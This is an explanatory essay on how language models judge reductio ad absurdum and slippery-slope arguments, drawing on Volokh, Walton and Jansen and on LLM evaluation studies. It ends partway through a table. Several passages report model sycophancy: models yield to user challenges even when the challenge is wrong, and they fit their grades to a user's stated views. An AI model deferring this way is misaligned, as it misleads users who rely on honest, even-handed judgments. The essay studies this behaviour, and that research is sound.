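# Evaluating language models on reductio and slippery-slope arguments in contested debates

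## The question and the ideas it needs

Reductio ad absurdum and slippery slope arguments both oppose something by pointing to what follows from it. A reductio ad absurdum, or reductio, rejects a claim because it logically implies something false, contradictory or unacceptable. A slippery slope argument rejects a first step because taking it would make a later, worse step more likely. Both kinds of argument can be good, but they are easy to take too far, and they are common in political disputes. They now appear in users' questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in texts that the models grade. It is an open question how well the models distinguish good arguments of these kinds from bad ones, and whether the politics of the argument or the user affects their judgments.

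In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) gives two examples of slippery-slope arguments. One speaker opposes gun registration because it might lead to gun prohibition. Another opposes bans on "partial-birth abortion", a political name for one method of abortion later in pregnancy, because they might lead to broader abortion restrictions. The arguments have the same form, but in American politics the first favours the right and the second favours the left.

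People commonly answer either speaker with "That's a slippery slope argument", as if that settled the matter. The philosopher Douglas Walton (2015), who quotes Volokh's pair in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, warns that this reply can put the speaker on the defensive before anyone has looked at the argument, because the label suggests a fallacy. Walton holds that slippery slope arguments can be reasonable, and gives the example of a father who warns his daughter not to try heroin even once. People in different political camps use these arguments. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, find them among civil libertarians and among both advocates and opponents of abortion rights. These users all oppose some change in the status quo.

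A fair judge would ask both of Volokh's speakers the same questions but might reach different verdicts. Volokh counts any case where one decision materially raises the chance that others will make a worse one as a slippery slope, and for him much depends on how likely the first step is to bring about the later one. A gun register would tell the police whose houses to search if the state later banned guns, and Volokh thinks this route to confiscation is fairly plausible. A ban on one abortion procedure creates no such list, so its critics need to point to some other route, perhaps a change in public attitudes. A judge might rate the two arguments differently for reasons like these or simply because they prefer one conclusion, and an observer couldn't tell which from the verdict alone. Researchers therefore try to build matched pairs of arguments, which are meant to be alike in form and quality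 and differ only in political direction.

Some voters already take political questions to AI. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 21% of US adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or issue in the midterm elections, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). An October Pew survey, which asked only about current use, found that 8% were seeking election information from chatbots (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Researchers are also exploring language models as graders of student essays. This use worries Gubelmann and Karray (2025, *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs’ Judgements*) because a politically biased grader would mark equally good essays differently.

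### Validity, soundness and weaker support

An argument has premises, which are the statements a speaker gives as reasons, and a conclusion, which those reasons are meant to support. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; therefore, she owns a Saturn. We can tell that this argument is valid without checking which car she owns.

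A valid argument can have false premises. For example, if all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, it follows that all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because its premises are false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is also true.

Bad arguments can have true conclusions too. Another example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the premises that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and concludes that he is a pope. All three statements were true during his papacy, but the argument is invalid because many people who live at the Vatican are not popes. Similarly, a bad slippery slope argument against gun registration gives us no reason to favour or oppose registration.

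The argument about the make of Elizabeth's car is a formal inference, which means its form alone guarantees the conclusion. It would still work with any other two things in place of the two makes, because every argument of the form "either P or Q; not P; therefore Q" is valid. Most everyday reasoning is looser. For example, someone might see that Elizabeth's car is not in the drive and conclude that she has probably gone out. This is a material inference, which depends on what the words mean and on how the world usually works. The premise makes the conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it, and one more fact, such as the car being at the mechanic's, can undermine the inference. In the Honda argument, a new fact could at most show that a premise was false, and the conclusion would still follow from the premises.

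Philosophers also use "material inference" for some inferences whose premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, if C is west of D, then D is east of C, because of what "west" and "east" mean. A simple test in *formal and material inference* (2020) shows that this inference doesn't hold by form alone, since it fails when "west" is replaced with "larger" and "east" with "older". Gubelmann and Karray exclude such cases from their experiments and study only material inferences that a further premise can undo. This narrower sense is the useful one for slippery-slope arguments.

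This looser kind of support comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, one way to analyse it is to ask how much more likely the premises make the conclusion. For an argument about what to do, the corresponding question is how far the premises, if accepted, support the recommended choice. The term "argument strength" covers both kinds of support.

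Volokh's two arguments are material inferences. The possibility that registration might lead to prohibition gives some reason to oppose registration. How strong that reason is depends on how likely registration is to lead to prohibition, how bad prohibition would be, and what registration would achieve in the meantime. Adding the premise that people should oppose anything that might lead to gun prohibition would make the argument valid. But that premise is very hard to believe, since almost any gun law has some small chance of leading to prohibition, so the weakness has moved from the inference to a premise. Asking a model only whether a slippery slope argument is valid therefore misses most of what makes such arguments good or bad. Validity matters much more for a reductio, because the speaker asserts that the absurd result follows logically from the claim.

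### Recognising, grading and being moved

In a cruder version of the gun argument, if the state registers guns this year, it will certainly seize every privately owned gun soon afterwards. This is overreach, because it presents a doubtful chain of events as certain. A researcher could test recognition by asking a language model whether the argument is bad, or test grading by asking for a score from one to ten. A competent grader should score the crude version below Volokh's "might lead to" version. The researcher could also ask the model whether the United States should register guns, once without the argument and once with it, and see whether the answer changes.

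A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. A model that calls every slippery slope argument a fallacy will catch all the bad ones but misjudge the good ones. A model that never changes its answer resists bad arguments only because it resists all arguments. A model may also identify exactly what is wrong with an argument when asked to assess it, then give in when a user makes the same argument in conversation.

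Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested that last possibility. They collected models' answers and reasoning on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as medicine, logic and everyday knowledge, then matched each model's answers with conflicting ones from other models. In one condition, the model compared its own answer with the conflicting one and chose the more accurate. In the other, the conflicting answer was presented as a user's challenge to the answer the model had just given. Models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a challenge. Challenges with detailed reasoning were more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

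These questions had known answers and no political content, and the models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, are now several generations behind current ones. So the experiment cannot show how a current model would treat an argument about guns. But it does show that a model that scores well as a judge may still be unsteady in conversation, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

Something similar may happen in people. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), volunteers or paid annotators read arguments, named any fallacy they saw and rated how convincing each argument was. The researchers suggest that a pleasant emotional tone may leave readers able to detect a fallacy but still receptive to the main claim, while fear and sadness may make the fallacy harder to see. They did not directly test these possible explanations of the ratings.

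### How a test of a language model works

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on what came before. The text a researcher gives the model is called the prompt. In a recognition test, the prompt contains an argument and an instruction, such as "answer 'valid' or 'invalid'". The researcher compares the model's answer with the correct label and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of arguments.

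Gubelmann and Karray built their arguments from templates. One concludes that the Republican Nikki Haley is preferable to the Democrat Kamala Harris because the speaker thinks Republicans are more competent on the issues that matter most to the speaker. If "more competent" is changed to "less competent", the reasons no longer support the conclusion. Versions that favour Harris name issues on which voters tend to trust Democrats. The researchers also reordered the premises, moved the conclusion to the end, or added an irrelevant sentence about the sun rising every day, none of which should make a difference. Using several wordings of the instruction and 0, 8 or 32 worked examples in the prompt, they expanded 384 basic English arguments into 3,216 test items. Such variations help show whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning or on surface features of the text.

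Models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Kim and Khashabi avoided this by having the model always take the most probable continuation. The other remedy is to ask each question many times. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) put 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions to five models, collected 50 responses to each question and recorded the majority answer as a baseline. The models then got the same questions with several short arguments for one side. When the arguments appeared as a single block of text, the number of questions with "yes" as Llama 3.3 70B's majority answer rose from 3 to 13. Without the baseline, those 13 "yes" answers might have been the model's existing opinions. The arguments were one-sided but not necessarily bad,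 so the change alone does not mean that the model reasoned poorly.

Grading is harder to check than labelling. Logic determines whether a formal inference is valid, but no rule determines whether an argument deserves a six or a seven, so researchers usually compare the model's score with people's scores. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests on argumentation, includes a task in which models rate arguments as low, average or high on a given dimension of quality. In its error analysis, *ArgBench* notes that these ratings are partly subjective because an argument's quality often depends on its audience. When a model and a human rater disagree, the human may be wrong.

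Human labels also differ in what they record. Some record whether a reader thought an argument was good, and others record whether it changed anybody's mind, which a bad argument can easily do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used labels of persuasion. All the models in the study agreed only slightly with people about which arguments had changed minds. They gave more weight to signs of credibility and to overlap in topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. The models therefore did poorly at predicting persuasion, but this is much weaker evidence about whether they can recognise good reasoning, since novelty and emotion are not obviously signs of it.

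A low score can also have a technical cause. On 76% of the argument-quality items in *ArgBench*, Qwen3-32b got stuck in reasoning loops and never finished. It sometimes reached the right label early but kept comparing alternatives until it ran out of tokens.

### Sycophancy and honest agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or seems to want. Agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, because users are often right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use simple arithmetic to separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, they count the agreement as sycophantic. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, they count it as genuine, even if the same readiness to agree produced the answer.

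A model that cannot subtract might say 5 out of ignorance rather than to agree with the user, so the researchers first asked each question neutrally and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They also found that sycophantic and genuine agreement correspond to patterns of internal activity that are nearly identical in the early layers but almost unrelated by layer 25. Artificially strengthening the sycophantic pattern left genuine agreement largely unchanged, so the two kinds of agreement differ inside the model as well as in how researchers sort the answers.

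The debate over gun registration has no agreed correct answer, so the method for sums does not transfer directly. A researcher can instead keep the question and the argument fixed and change only what the user says they believe. Suppose a model gives the gun argument a seven when the user says they oppose registration and a four when the user says they support it. The user's view doesn't affect the strength of the argument, so the difference is evidence of sycophancy, whichever grade is more accurate.

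A model's stance is the side of the question its answer takes. A change of stance is harder to interpret when the user supplies the argument, because the model may be deferring to the user or responding to a consideration worth taking into account. Cisneros-Velarde tried to separate these by replacing the arguments for each question with arguments from another question. The models then gave fewer answers on the favoured side, which Cisneros-Velarde takes as evidence that the changes were mostly due to the arguments' content rather than sycophancy. The swap rules out a model that agrees after reading any argument at all. It is weaker evidence against subtler deference, because a model can infer a user's view on guns from arguments about guns but not from arguments about an unrelated topic.

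## When a reductio ad absurdum refutes and when it overreaches

A reductio has two premises and a conclusion. If T stands for the claim under attack and C for its supposed consequence, the argument runs:

1. If T is true, then C is true.
2. C is absurd.
3. Therefore, T is not true.

This argument is valid as long as "absurd" means at least "false", and logicians call its form modus tollens. So when a reductio of this form goes wrong, one of its premises is false. Either T doesn't imply C, or C isn't absurd.

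Henrike Jansen's *Refuting a Standpoint by Appealing to Its Outcomes* (2007) traces reductio ad absurdum to ancient Greek mathematics. To prove a statement, a mathematician assumed its opposite and derived consequences that could not all be true. The classic example is the proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers equals it. Suppose √2 = p/q in lowest terms, so that p and q share no factor greater than 1. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even, and p must be even too. Write p as 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is also even. But then p and q share the factor 2, which is a contradiction, so no such fraction exists.

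Plato's Socrates argued more loosely. In the *Meno*, he supports the view that virtue is not teachable by arguing that if it were, there would be teachers of virtue, and they would be able to teach their own sons. But Pericles, Themistocles and Aristides did not succeed in making their sons virtuous. The consequence is false but not contradictory, so it takes observation to show that it is false.

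Modern authors similarly distinguish strong from weak reductios. In a strong reductio, the claim contradicts itself or the opponent's other commitments. In a weak one, the consequence conflicts with generally accepted facts or norms. The names describe the kind of absurdity rather than the strength of the argument, so a weak reductio can be very convincing.

Jansen's example of a strong reductio concerns the traditional view that a non-physical mind interacts with a physical body. A critic argues that only physical things can causally affect physical things, so a non-physical mind couldn't interact with the body. The contradiction depends on the critic's premise about causes, which a defender could reject. The proof that the square root of 2 is irrational can't be rejected in this way, because it uses only settled facts about whole numbers.

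### Counterexamples and refutational analogies

Political reductios are mostly weak in Jansen's sense, because they appeal to what people accept about facts and values. She finds two kinds in the literature, one of which uses a counterexample. Suppose a grocery store bans animals under all conditions. Then a blind customer who depends on a guide dog could never go in, and might starve. Nobody thinks the store should keep that customer out, so the rule is wrong as written.

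Jansen takes a political counterexample from Barnett and Bedau, in which a speaker defends firearms control. Laid out in steps, it reads:

1. Opposition to firearms control is untenable, because
2. anyone who opposes firearms control must support the sale of firearms in any store, even to children, and
3. that is intolerable.

The speaker treats opposition to gun control as a general rule, then points to a case that the rule covers but nobody can accept. One such case refutes a rule that has no exceptions.

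The other kind is the refutational analogy, in which a speaker argues that the same reasoning would justify a comparable but absurd conclusion. Jansen's main example comes from a 1981 book on debating:

1. It is wrong to reason that the United States should oppose self-determination for Third World countries because their peoples lack successful experience of democratic government, because
2. anyone who reasons this way should also say that nobody may go near water without successful experience of swimming, and
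3. that is absurd, since nobody would ever learn to swim.

Jansen then rewrites the argument to start from the swimming case. In this version, people should not stay away from water just because they lack experience, and since the two cases are comparable, the reasoning about self-determination is wrong too. This makes the comparison explicit. The point about swimming follows from the point about government only with the added premise that the cases are alike in the ways that matter.

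People learn to swim by swimming and arguably learn to govern by governing, so in both cases requiring experience first would keep them from ever starting. But a beginner can practise in shallow water, and a failed government can harm millions of people. A critic of the analogy would have to show that these differences matter more than this similarity, for example by arguing that a people could first gain experience by running its own towns.

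A refutational analogy attacks only the power of a reason to justify a conclusion, as Jansen (2007) explains in a companion paper, *Common Ground, Argument Form and Analogical Reductio ad Absurdum*. Suppose someone argues that a corporation cannot make an oral contract because it has no tongue. The reply is that, by this reasoning, it could not make a written contract either, because it has no hand. This refutes the reason about tongues, but there might still be another legal reason to refuse oral contracts from corporations. Similarly, even if the swimming analogy succeeds, it refutes only one reason for opposing self-determination, so a speaker who treats it as proof that the United States should support self-determination is overreaching.

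### Logical and causal consequences

People easily confuse a reductio with an argument from negative consequences, which opposes an action because of its bad effects. Jansen distinguishes them by whether a claim logically implies the consequence, as in a reductio, or an action causes it.

She notes that legal writers often use "reductio ad absurdum" for both. Lawyers sometimes urge a court to reject a claim because granting it would bring a flood of similar claims, which is a prediction about what people will do. Another legal argument is that if artificial insemination by a donor counted as adultery, a woman could commit adultery with a dead man, since a donor may die before his semen is used. That conclusion follows from what the proposed definition of adultery would cover, not from a prediction.

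The distinction gets harder when a reductio itself relies on causes. A Dutch newspaper argued that humans and other meat-eaters are innately friendly, because otherwise they would have eaten their offspring and died out long ago. Jansen counts this as a reductio and gives three clues for telling such cases from arguments from negative consequences:

| Clue | Causal reductio | Argument from negative consequences |
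|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A statement of fact | A judgement about what is good or what to do |
| Objection to the consequence | It is false | It is undesirable |
| The "if" | Imagines something the speaker thinks is untrue | Describes an action that people could really take |

English grammar also often helps distinguish a reductio from a prediction. People tend to phrase a reductio as "if they were, they would have" and a prediction as "if we do, it will". But they also put predictions in the first form, so the wording isn't decisive.

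These clues don't settle every case. Counterexamples and refutational analogies can also support conclusions about what to do, and their consequences can also be undesirable. Jansen concludes that how bad the consequence is isn't a reliable test. Someone who warns of bad effects can admit that good effects might outweigh them, whereas someone who offers a reductio presents the consequence as so absurd that nothing could outweigh it, but speakers usually leave that judgement unstated. Jansen therefore accepts that analysts will sometimes be unable to classify an argument.

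The firearms example shows why the difference still matters. "If you oppose firearms control, you must accept the sale of guns to children" is about what a position commits someone to, so figures on how many children would buy guns have no bearing on it. "If we don't control firearms, more children will get hold of them" is a prediction, which the same figures could support or refute. A speaker can easily shift from one to the other, and a judge who misses the shift will ask for the wrong kind of evidence. Jansen also treats slippery slope arguments as reductios when logical commitment, rather than cause and effect, links their steps.

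### Unwelcome is not the same as false

The word "absurd" can hide a different mistake. In *And then you are left holding the baby!*, van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) compare three arguments against evolution. All three start from the premise that, if the theory were true, humans would be descended from apes. The first adds, falsely, that genetic research shows they aren't, but its reasoning is valid. The second adds that the idea is horrible, which is a fallacy because something horrible can still be true. The third adds only that the idea is "absurd", which could mean either untrue or awful. A listener who assumes that the speaker is being reasonable may take it to mean untrue.

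*Argumentum ad consequentiam* is the fallacy of arguing that something is true or false because its consequences are welcome or unwelcome. People reject plain examples of it. In *Ordinary Language Users' Assessments of Misuse of Argument Schemes*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2005) asked Dutch secondary-school pupils to rate how reasonable the last turn in short dialogues was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, a speaker says the sun is unlikely ever to burn up because life on earth would then be impossible. Arguments like this scored 2.64 on average, while sound arguments for or against a plan based on its effects scored 5.03.

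The 2019 experiment tested whether the fallacy looks better when ambiguous wording disguises it as a legitimate argument about what to do. In one dialogue, Sanne and Alex discuss whether men are more rational than women. Sanne says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because seeing it that way would give men an unintended advantage in job applications and promotions. This reason is relevant if Sanne means that people shouldn't treat rationality as a male trait, but irrelevant if Sanne means that men are not in fact more rational.

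Thirty-one adults with no training in argumentation theory read 35 dialogues on paper. There were seven types of dialogue, with five examples of each, including personal attacks that helped to conceal the purpose of the study. The participants used the same seven-point scale, with these average results:

| Final turn of the dialogue | Average score |
|---|---|
| Open appeal to consequences for a factual claim | 2.10 |
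| Disguised appeal to consequences for a factual claim | 3.13 |
| Sound argument from the effects of an action | 5.58 |
| Other sound argument | 5.10 |

The disguise raised the score by about one point, a statistically significant difference. But the disguised fallacies scored below the middle of the scale and well below the sound arguments, so participants were not completely fooled. The experiment was small and tested only fallacies disguised as arguments about what to do. Van Eemeren and Garssen left those disguised as reductios for later research. The word "absurd" may well have a similar effect, but these figures don't establish that.

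The 2005 study also included false analogies, which bear more directly on refutational analogies. In one, a speaker argues that soccer should change its rules to please spectators because companies change their products to please consumers. Three argumentation scholars had agreed that the analogies were fallacious. The pupils rated them 3.41 on average, compared with 5.02 for reasonable comparisons. So ordinary readers can recognise a bad comparison, at least when researchers make it as clear as possible, but political speakers have an incentive to make it less clear.

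### Judging the implication

Current language models prove research-level theorems, so they are unlikely to have trouble following a proof by contradiction. The hard part is judging whether C follows from T and whether C is really absurd.

Many overdrawn reductios replace the opponent's view with a cruder one. The argument that opposing gun control means letting stores sell guns to children works against somebody who believes that the state may never restrict gun sales. But most people who say they "oppose gun control" probably mean something narrower, such as that adults should not need a licence. That view leads to the absurd result only if the speaker adds a principle that the opponent doesn't hold.

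Arguments for right-leaning conclusions can have the same fault of turning a limited position into an unlimited one. Suppose someone opposes a minimum wage of $20 an hour by asking why, if $20 is good, the law shouldn't require $200. The absurd result follows from the principle that a higher minimum wage is always better, but a supporter of $20 is more likely to think that a moderate rise does more good than harm and that a huge one would not.

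Either argument would be good against an opponent who really held the unlimited position, so the same words can refute one person and misrepresent another. A test item for a language model therefore has a much clearer answer when it states T precisely. If the item says only that somebody "opposes gun control", the model's answer has to rest on an assumption about what that person believes, and two reasonable judges could make different assumptions.

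A reductio can also overreach in its conclusion. One standard Jansen collects from textbooks is that the alternatives must exhaust the possibilities. Refuting T doesn't establish a particular alternative if others remain. If having no firearms control is intolerable, there should be some control, but that could be anything from a minimum age for buyers to a total ban. Similarly, the absurdity of a $200 minimum wage doesn't show that there should be no minimum wage.

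Whether a refutational analogy shows that a view has an absurd implication depends on whether the two cases belong in the same category. Jansen quotes a letter to a Dutch newspaper about the view that judges must not wear veils because they have to give an impression of impartiality. The writer asked whether a black judge should also powder his face white. The comparison damages the argument for a ban if the relevant category is "features of a judge that might make some people doubt their impartiality", since that includes both a veil and a skin colour. If the category is "visible signs of a belief that a judge has chosen to display", only the veil belongs. Supporters of the ban will prefer the narrower category, but opponents may reply that a believer doesn't experience a religious duty as a choice.

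Disagreements of this kind can look like hypocrisy. *Rational Hypocrisy* (Rai and Holyoak, 2014) examines accusations that somebody has applied different standards to similar cases. People were more likely to see hypocrisy when they thought the two cases were more likely to belong to the same category. Somebody who accepts one case and rejects the other may therefore be honest and consistent, because they put the cases in different categories. To show that they are inconsistent, a critic has to point to the two verdicts and also argue that the cases belong in the same category.

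### Judging the absurdity

Textbook examples of reductio tend to end in something that everybody finds ridiculous, such as a ban on bathtubs because people get hurt in them. Jansen points out that a textbook has to make sense to any reader, while a speaker only has to persuade a particular audience. For example, a speaker might argue that banning cannabis for its stupefying effects is ridiculous because the state would then have to ban alcohol too. Winemakers will find a ban on alcohol absurd, but people who have lived with alcoholism may think it is a good idea.

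Another of Jansen's examples appeals to left-wing listeners. A speaker argues that it is ridiculous not to make the tobacco industry pay for smokers' illnesses, because then the "polluter pays" principle should not apply to the environment either. The argument works only on listeners who support the principle. Someone who thinks the principle already goes too far can accept the comparison without feeling pressed to accept the conclusion.

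Whether both sides find C absurd therefore depends partly on the people in the dispute. A speaker who wants to change an opponent's mind needs a C that the opponent finds unacceptable, but if the aim is only to rally supporters, it is enough that they find it unacceptable. A model that grades such an argument can't rely only on its own judgment of C. Its evaluation needs to specify whose beliefs it assumes, and keep the same assumption for arguments from the other side.

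Ridicule makes a reductio harder to judge. Several authors whom Jansen discusses say refutational analogies are very persuasive because of their humour and irony. Jansen thinks they persuade by appealing to shared norms, and adds that when the appeal succeeds, the audience may forget to ask whether the comparison holds. An obviously absurd C can therefore distract people from a weak link between T and C. A sensible judge checks that link separately and asks whether the argument would seem as good if C were dull.

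### Three replies

An opponent who faces a reductio can deny the implication, accept the consequence or narrow the claim. The grocer with the sign about animals could deny that the rule implies anyone will starve, because a blind customer who cannot come in might send a friend or order by telephone. This reply defeats only the last step of the argument. The sign still implies that the customer can never enter, and most people would find that bad enough. When a reductio has several steps, a judge needs to check each one and see how much of the argument survives if one fails.

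Accepting the consequence means keeping the claim and denying that C is absurd. Jansen gives the example of an argument that there are no free actions, because all human actions are natural events, all natural events have causes, and a free action would have no cause. Opponents of determinism find this conclusion false and reject one of the premises, while determinists accept it as a surprising truth. Both sides can agree that the reasoning is valid, so checking the logic again won't resolve their disagreement.

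Accepting C can be reasonable, since people have sometimes found a true consequence absurd only because it was unfamiliar. But anyone who accepts C has to accept it in other arguments too. For example, someone who answers the cannabis argument by agreeing that the state should ban alcohol can't later defend the sale of wine as a harmless freedom.

The grocer's best reply is to narrow the claim by adding "except guide dogs" to the sign. This concedes that the original rule was wrong but keeps most of its purpose. Similarly, an opponent of gun control can say they object only to restrictions on adults. Narrowing is reasonable when there is an independent reason for the exception. Customers need their guide dogs in a way they don't need their pets, and the law already treats children differently from adults in many other areas. If the only reason for an exception is that it blocks the reductio,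 the critic can fairly ask what principle is left.

These replies are easier to see if we think of a reductio as a conversation. One person holds T. The other gets them to agree to further premises and shows that T and those premises together lead to an absurdity. In a written proof, a single author plays both parts and assumes a claim only to refute it, which may be one reason mathematics students often find such proofs unconvincing.

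In Plato's dialogues, Socrates' partner asserts one thing, then agrees to two more, and Socrates shows that these two imply the original assertion is false. Scholars of Plato mostly hold that this proves only that the partner can't keep all three beliefs. To conclude that the original assertion is the false one, Socrates would need the other two to be more certain. Mathematicians usually have that certainty because they rely on proven results. In politics, the additional premises are often as disputed as the claim itself.

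### Putting numbers on the choice

Sometimes T makes C likely without guaranteeing it, and people are usually not certain about T or C themselves. Probabilities can represent both kinds of uncertainty. The psychology article *The rationality of informal argumentation* uses them to analyze several traditional fallacies, and presents a theory in which arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content. For a reductio, a basic rule of probability gives a useful limit.

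Write P(T) for the probability that T is true, P(C) for the probability that C is true, and P(C|T) for the probability of C if T is true. For moral and political claims, these numbers measure how confident a person is. C can't be less probable than T and C together, so

P(C) ≥ P(T and C) = P(T) × P(C|T).

Dividing by P(C|T), as long as it isn't zero, gives

P(T) ≤ P(C) / P(C|T).

The right-hand side is the highest probability a person can coherently give T. Suppose T is a sweeping rejection of firearms control, C is the claim that stores should be free to sell guns to children, and a person gives C a probability of 0.05. If they think T would very probably commit them to C, with P(C|T) = 0.9, they can give T a probability of at most 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.06, so they must reject T almost as firmly as C. If they think the link is much weaker, with P(C|T) = 0.3, the maximum rises to about 0.17.

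If P(C|T) is only 0.05, the ceiling is 1, so the argument places no limit on P(T). This happens when an opponent holds only that adults shouldn't need a licence, because that view makes the sale of guns to children no more acceptable than before. C is still absurd, but its absurdity is no longer evidence against T. At the other extreme, the strong reductio of Greek mathematics shows that a claim implies a contradiction, which has a probability of zero, so the claim must also have a probability of zero.

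Suppose someone starts with P(T) = 0.7, P(C|T) = 0.9 and P(C) = 0.05. These numbers are incoherent, because P(C) must be at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The person can lower P(T) to about 0.06, as the critic wants. They can instead accept the consequence by raising P(C) to at least 0.63, or deny the implication by lowering P(C|T) to about 0.07. They could also adjust all three numbers by smaller amounts. The inequality rules out the original combination but gives no reason to prefer one repair over another.

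A valid reductio therefore shows that at least one of the three judgements must be given up, but not which one. That choice should depend on how much independent support each judgement has. Most people have much better grounds for opposing the sale of guns to children than for any general theory of gun rights, so it is usually sensible to give up a sweeping T. When C is merely unfamiliar or unpopular, as in the dispute about free will, the case for giving up T is weaker.

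A researcher could use the same inequality to test a language model. The model would first estimate P(T), P(C) and P(C|T) in separate conversations, then read the reductio and estimate them again. If the first estimates were incoherent, the second set would show which ones the model changed. It might lower P(T) when the argument favours one political side and raise P(C) when the argument favours the other. Either change could be coherent by itself, so the researcher would still have to check whether the two implications were equally strong and the two consequences equally hard to accept.

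## What makes a slippery slope argument strong or weak

A reductio fails if the absurd result doesn't follow from the claim, but a slippery slope argument can be reasonable even if the predicted outcome is unlikely. For example, someone can think that gun registration will probably never lead to gun prohibition and still have a good reason to oppose registration. Judging that reason requires estimates that speakers rarely give. It also requires some agreement about what counts as a slippery slope argument, which scholars define in several ways.

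### Four definitions

Volokh's definition is the broadest. It covers any way the first decision can make the worse one more likely, whether logical or psychological, gradual or sudden, because a voter who fears the later decision has reason to care about all of them.

Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, describe slippery slopes as "slopes of arguments". People in law and politics have to justify their decisions, and accepting one justification can make them more likely to accept the next, until they reach a "danger case" that is clearly unacceptable today. This description leaves out chains in which one event causes another without anyone having to accept an argument.

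In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) count an argument as a slippery slope only if the speaker fears that people will change their minds about the bad outcome. Suppose an opponent of legal cannabis warns that attitudes to harder drugs will soften until cocaine becomes legal too. That is a slippery slope argument, whereas a warning about more lung disease is an ordinary argument from negative consequences.

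Walton adds that the person who takes the first step can stop early on, but at some point loses control and can no longer avoid a catastrophe.

These definitions classify Volokh's own example differently. A gun register would make confiscation easier, which is enough for Volokh to call it a slippery slope. It isn't clearly enough for Corner and colleagues, since voters could find confiscation more practical but dislike it as much as ever. Walton thinks it is unclear whether the one-sentence arguments about guns and abortion are slippery slopes or only arguments from negative consequences. So if researchers label test items by Walton's definition, a language model that follows Volokh's will lose points just for defining the term differently.

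### Causes, precedents and vague words

In a 1992 book, Walton sorted slippery slopes by whether causes, precedents, vague words or all three move them along. In one causal example, a factory dumps toxic waste into a stream. The waste flows into a river, builds up in fish and finally poisons people's drinking water. In his review of the book, *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, van der Burg (1993) objects that this is a single decision followed by a chain of natural events, like throwing a snowball and starting an avalanche. He thinks a slippery slope needs a series of similar actions by the same person or institution, such as someone getting up at 7.40 instead of 7.30, and then later and later.

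A precedent slope relies on the duty to treat like cases alike. In 1989, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protected a protester who had burned an American flag. Justice William Brennan asked whether a state that could punish flag burning could also ban the burning of state flags or copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. Judges would have to decide which symbols were special enough to protect, and Brennan thought they would end up imposing their own political preferences.

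Other slopes depend on vague words. One more day of pregnancy never seems to change what a foetus is, so anyone who allows abortion on one day seems bound to allow it on the next, right up to birth. The same reasoning, applied backwards from birth to conception, supports a complete ban. According to van der Burg, Walton answers that a vague term doesn't oblige us to treat all neighbouring cases alike, so any line within the unclear area is acceptable, even an arbitrary one.

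This reasoning resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so if we keep taking grains, we seem forced to call the last grain a heap. The paradox shows how a series of small steps can cross an important boundary when no single step seems to. It isn't a slippery slope argument, though, because nobody is deciding what to do or warning of a danger.

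Walton's combined kind of slippery slope argument adds a changing climate of opinion. Someone might argue that legal voluntary euthanasia would make the public more tolerant of ending lives in general, that each case would set a precedent for the next, and that nobody can say exactly who counts as "terminally ill". Many political slippery slope arguments combine several kinds of claim this way, and they are hard to test because each claim needs different evidence.

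### The grey zone

Walton's later paper tries to find one pattern behind all four kinds. In simplified form, his basic scheme runs:

1. Someone is considering a first step.
2. That step would lead to another, and so on to a last step.
3. The sequence contains a grey zone, which has no clear beginning or end.
4. Until some point in the grey zone, the person can still stop.
5. After that point, they can't.
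6. The last step is a catastrophe.
7. Therefore, they should not take the first step.

Walton's model example is a father who warns his daughter about heroin. At first she would take the drug again because it is pleasurable, and later withdrawal symptoms would make it very hard to stop. Walton calls such forces "drivers". People differ in how quickly they become addicted, so she can't know in advance when she would lose control. "I'll stop in time" is therefore a poor reply, even though she could stop at first.

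Political speakers seldom supply every part of the scheme. In February 2015, Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, to prevent some inherited diseases. Critics called it the first step towards "designer babies". *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton thinks this reply succeeds until the critics say what steps would lead from this procedure to designer babies. But a careful critic would claim only that the first approval makes later ones more likely, and the reply doesn't address that claim.

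### Questions for the gun and abortion arguments

Walton later published five critical questions for slippery slope arguments. Hinton (2020) lists and criticises them in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objecting that all but the one about the outcome merely ask for information, so no answer to them could show that the argument fails. They are still useful for finding where it might fail. The table applies them to Volokh's pair, along with Walton's question about whether a bright line could stop the slide.

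| Question | Gun registration might lead to prohibition | A ban on one abortion procedure might lead to broader restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps does the speaker state? | None | None |
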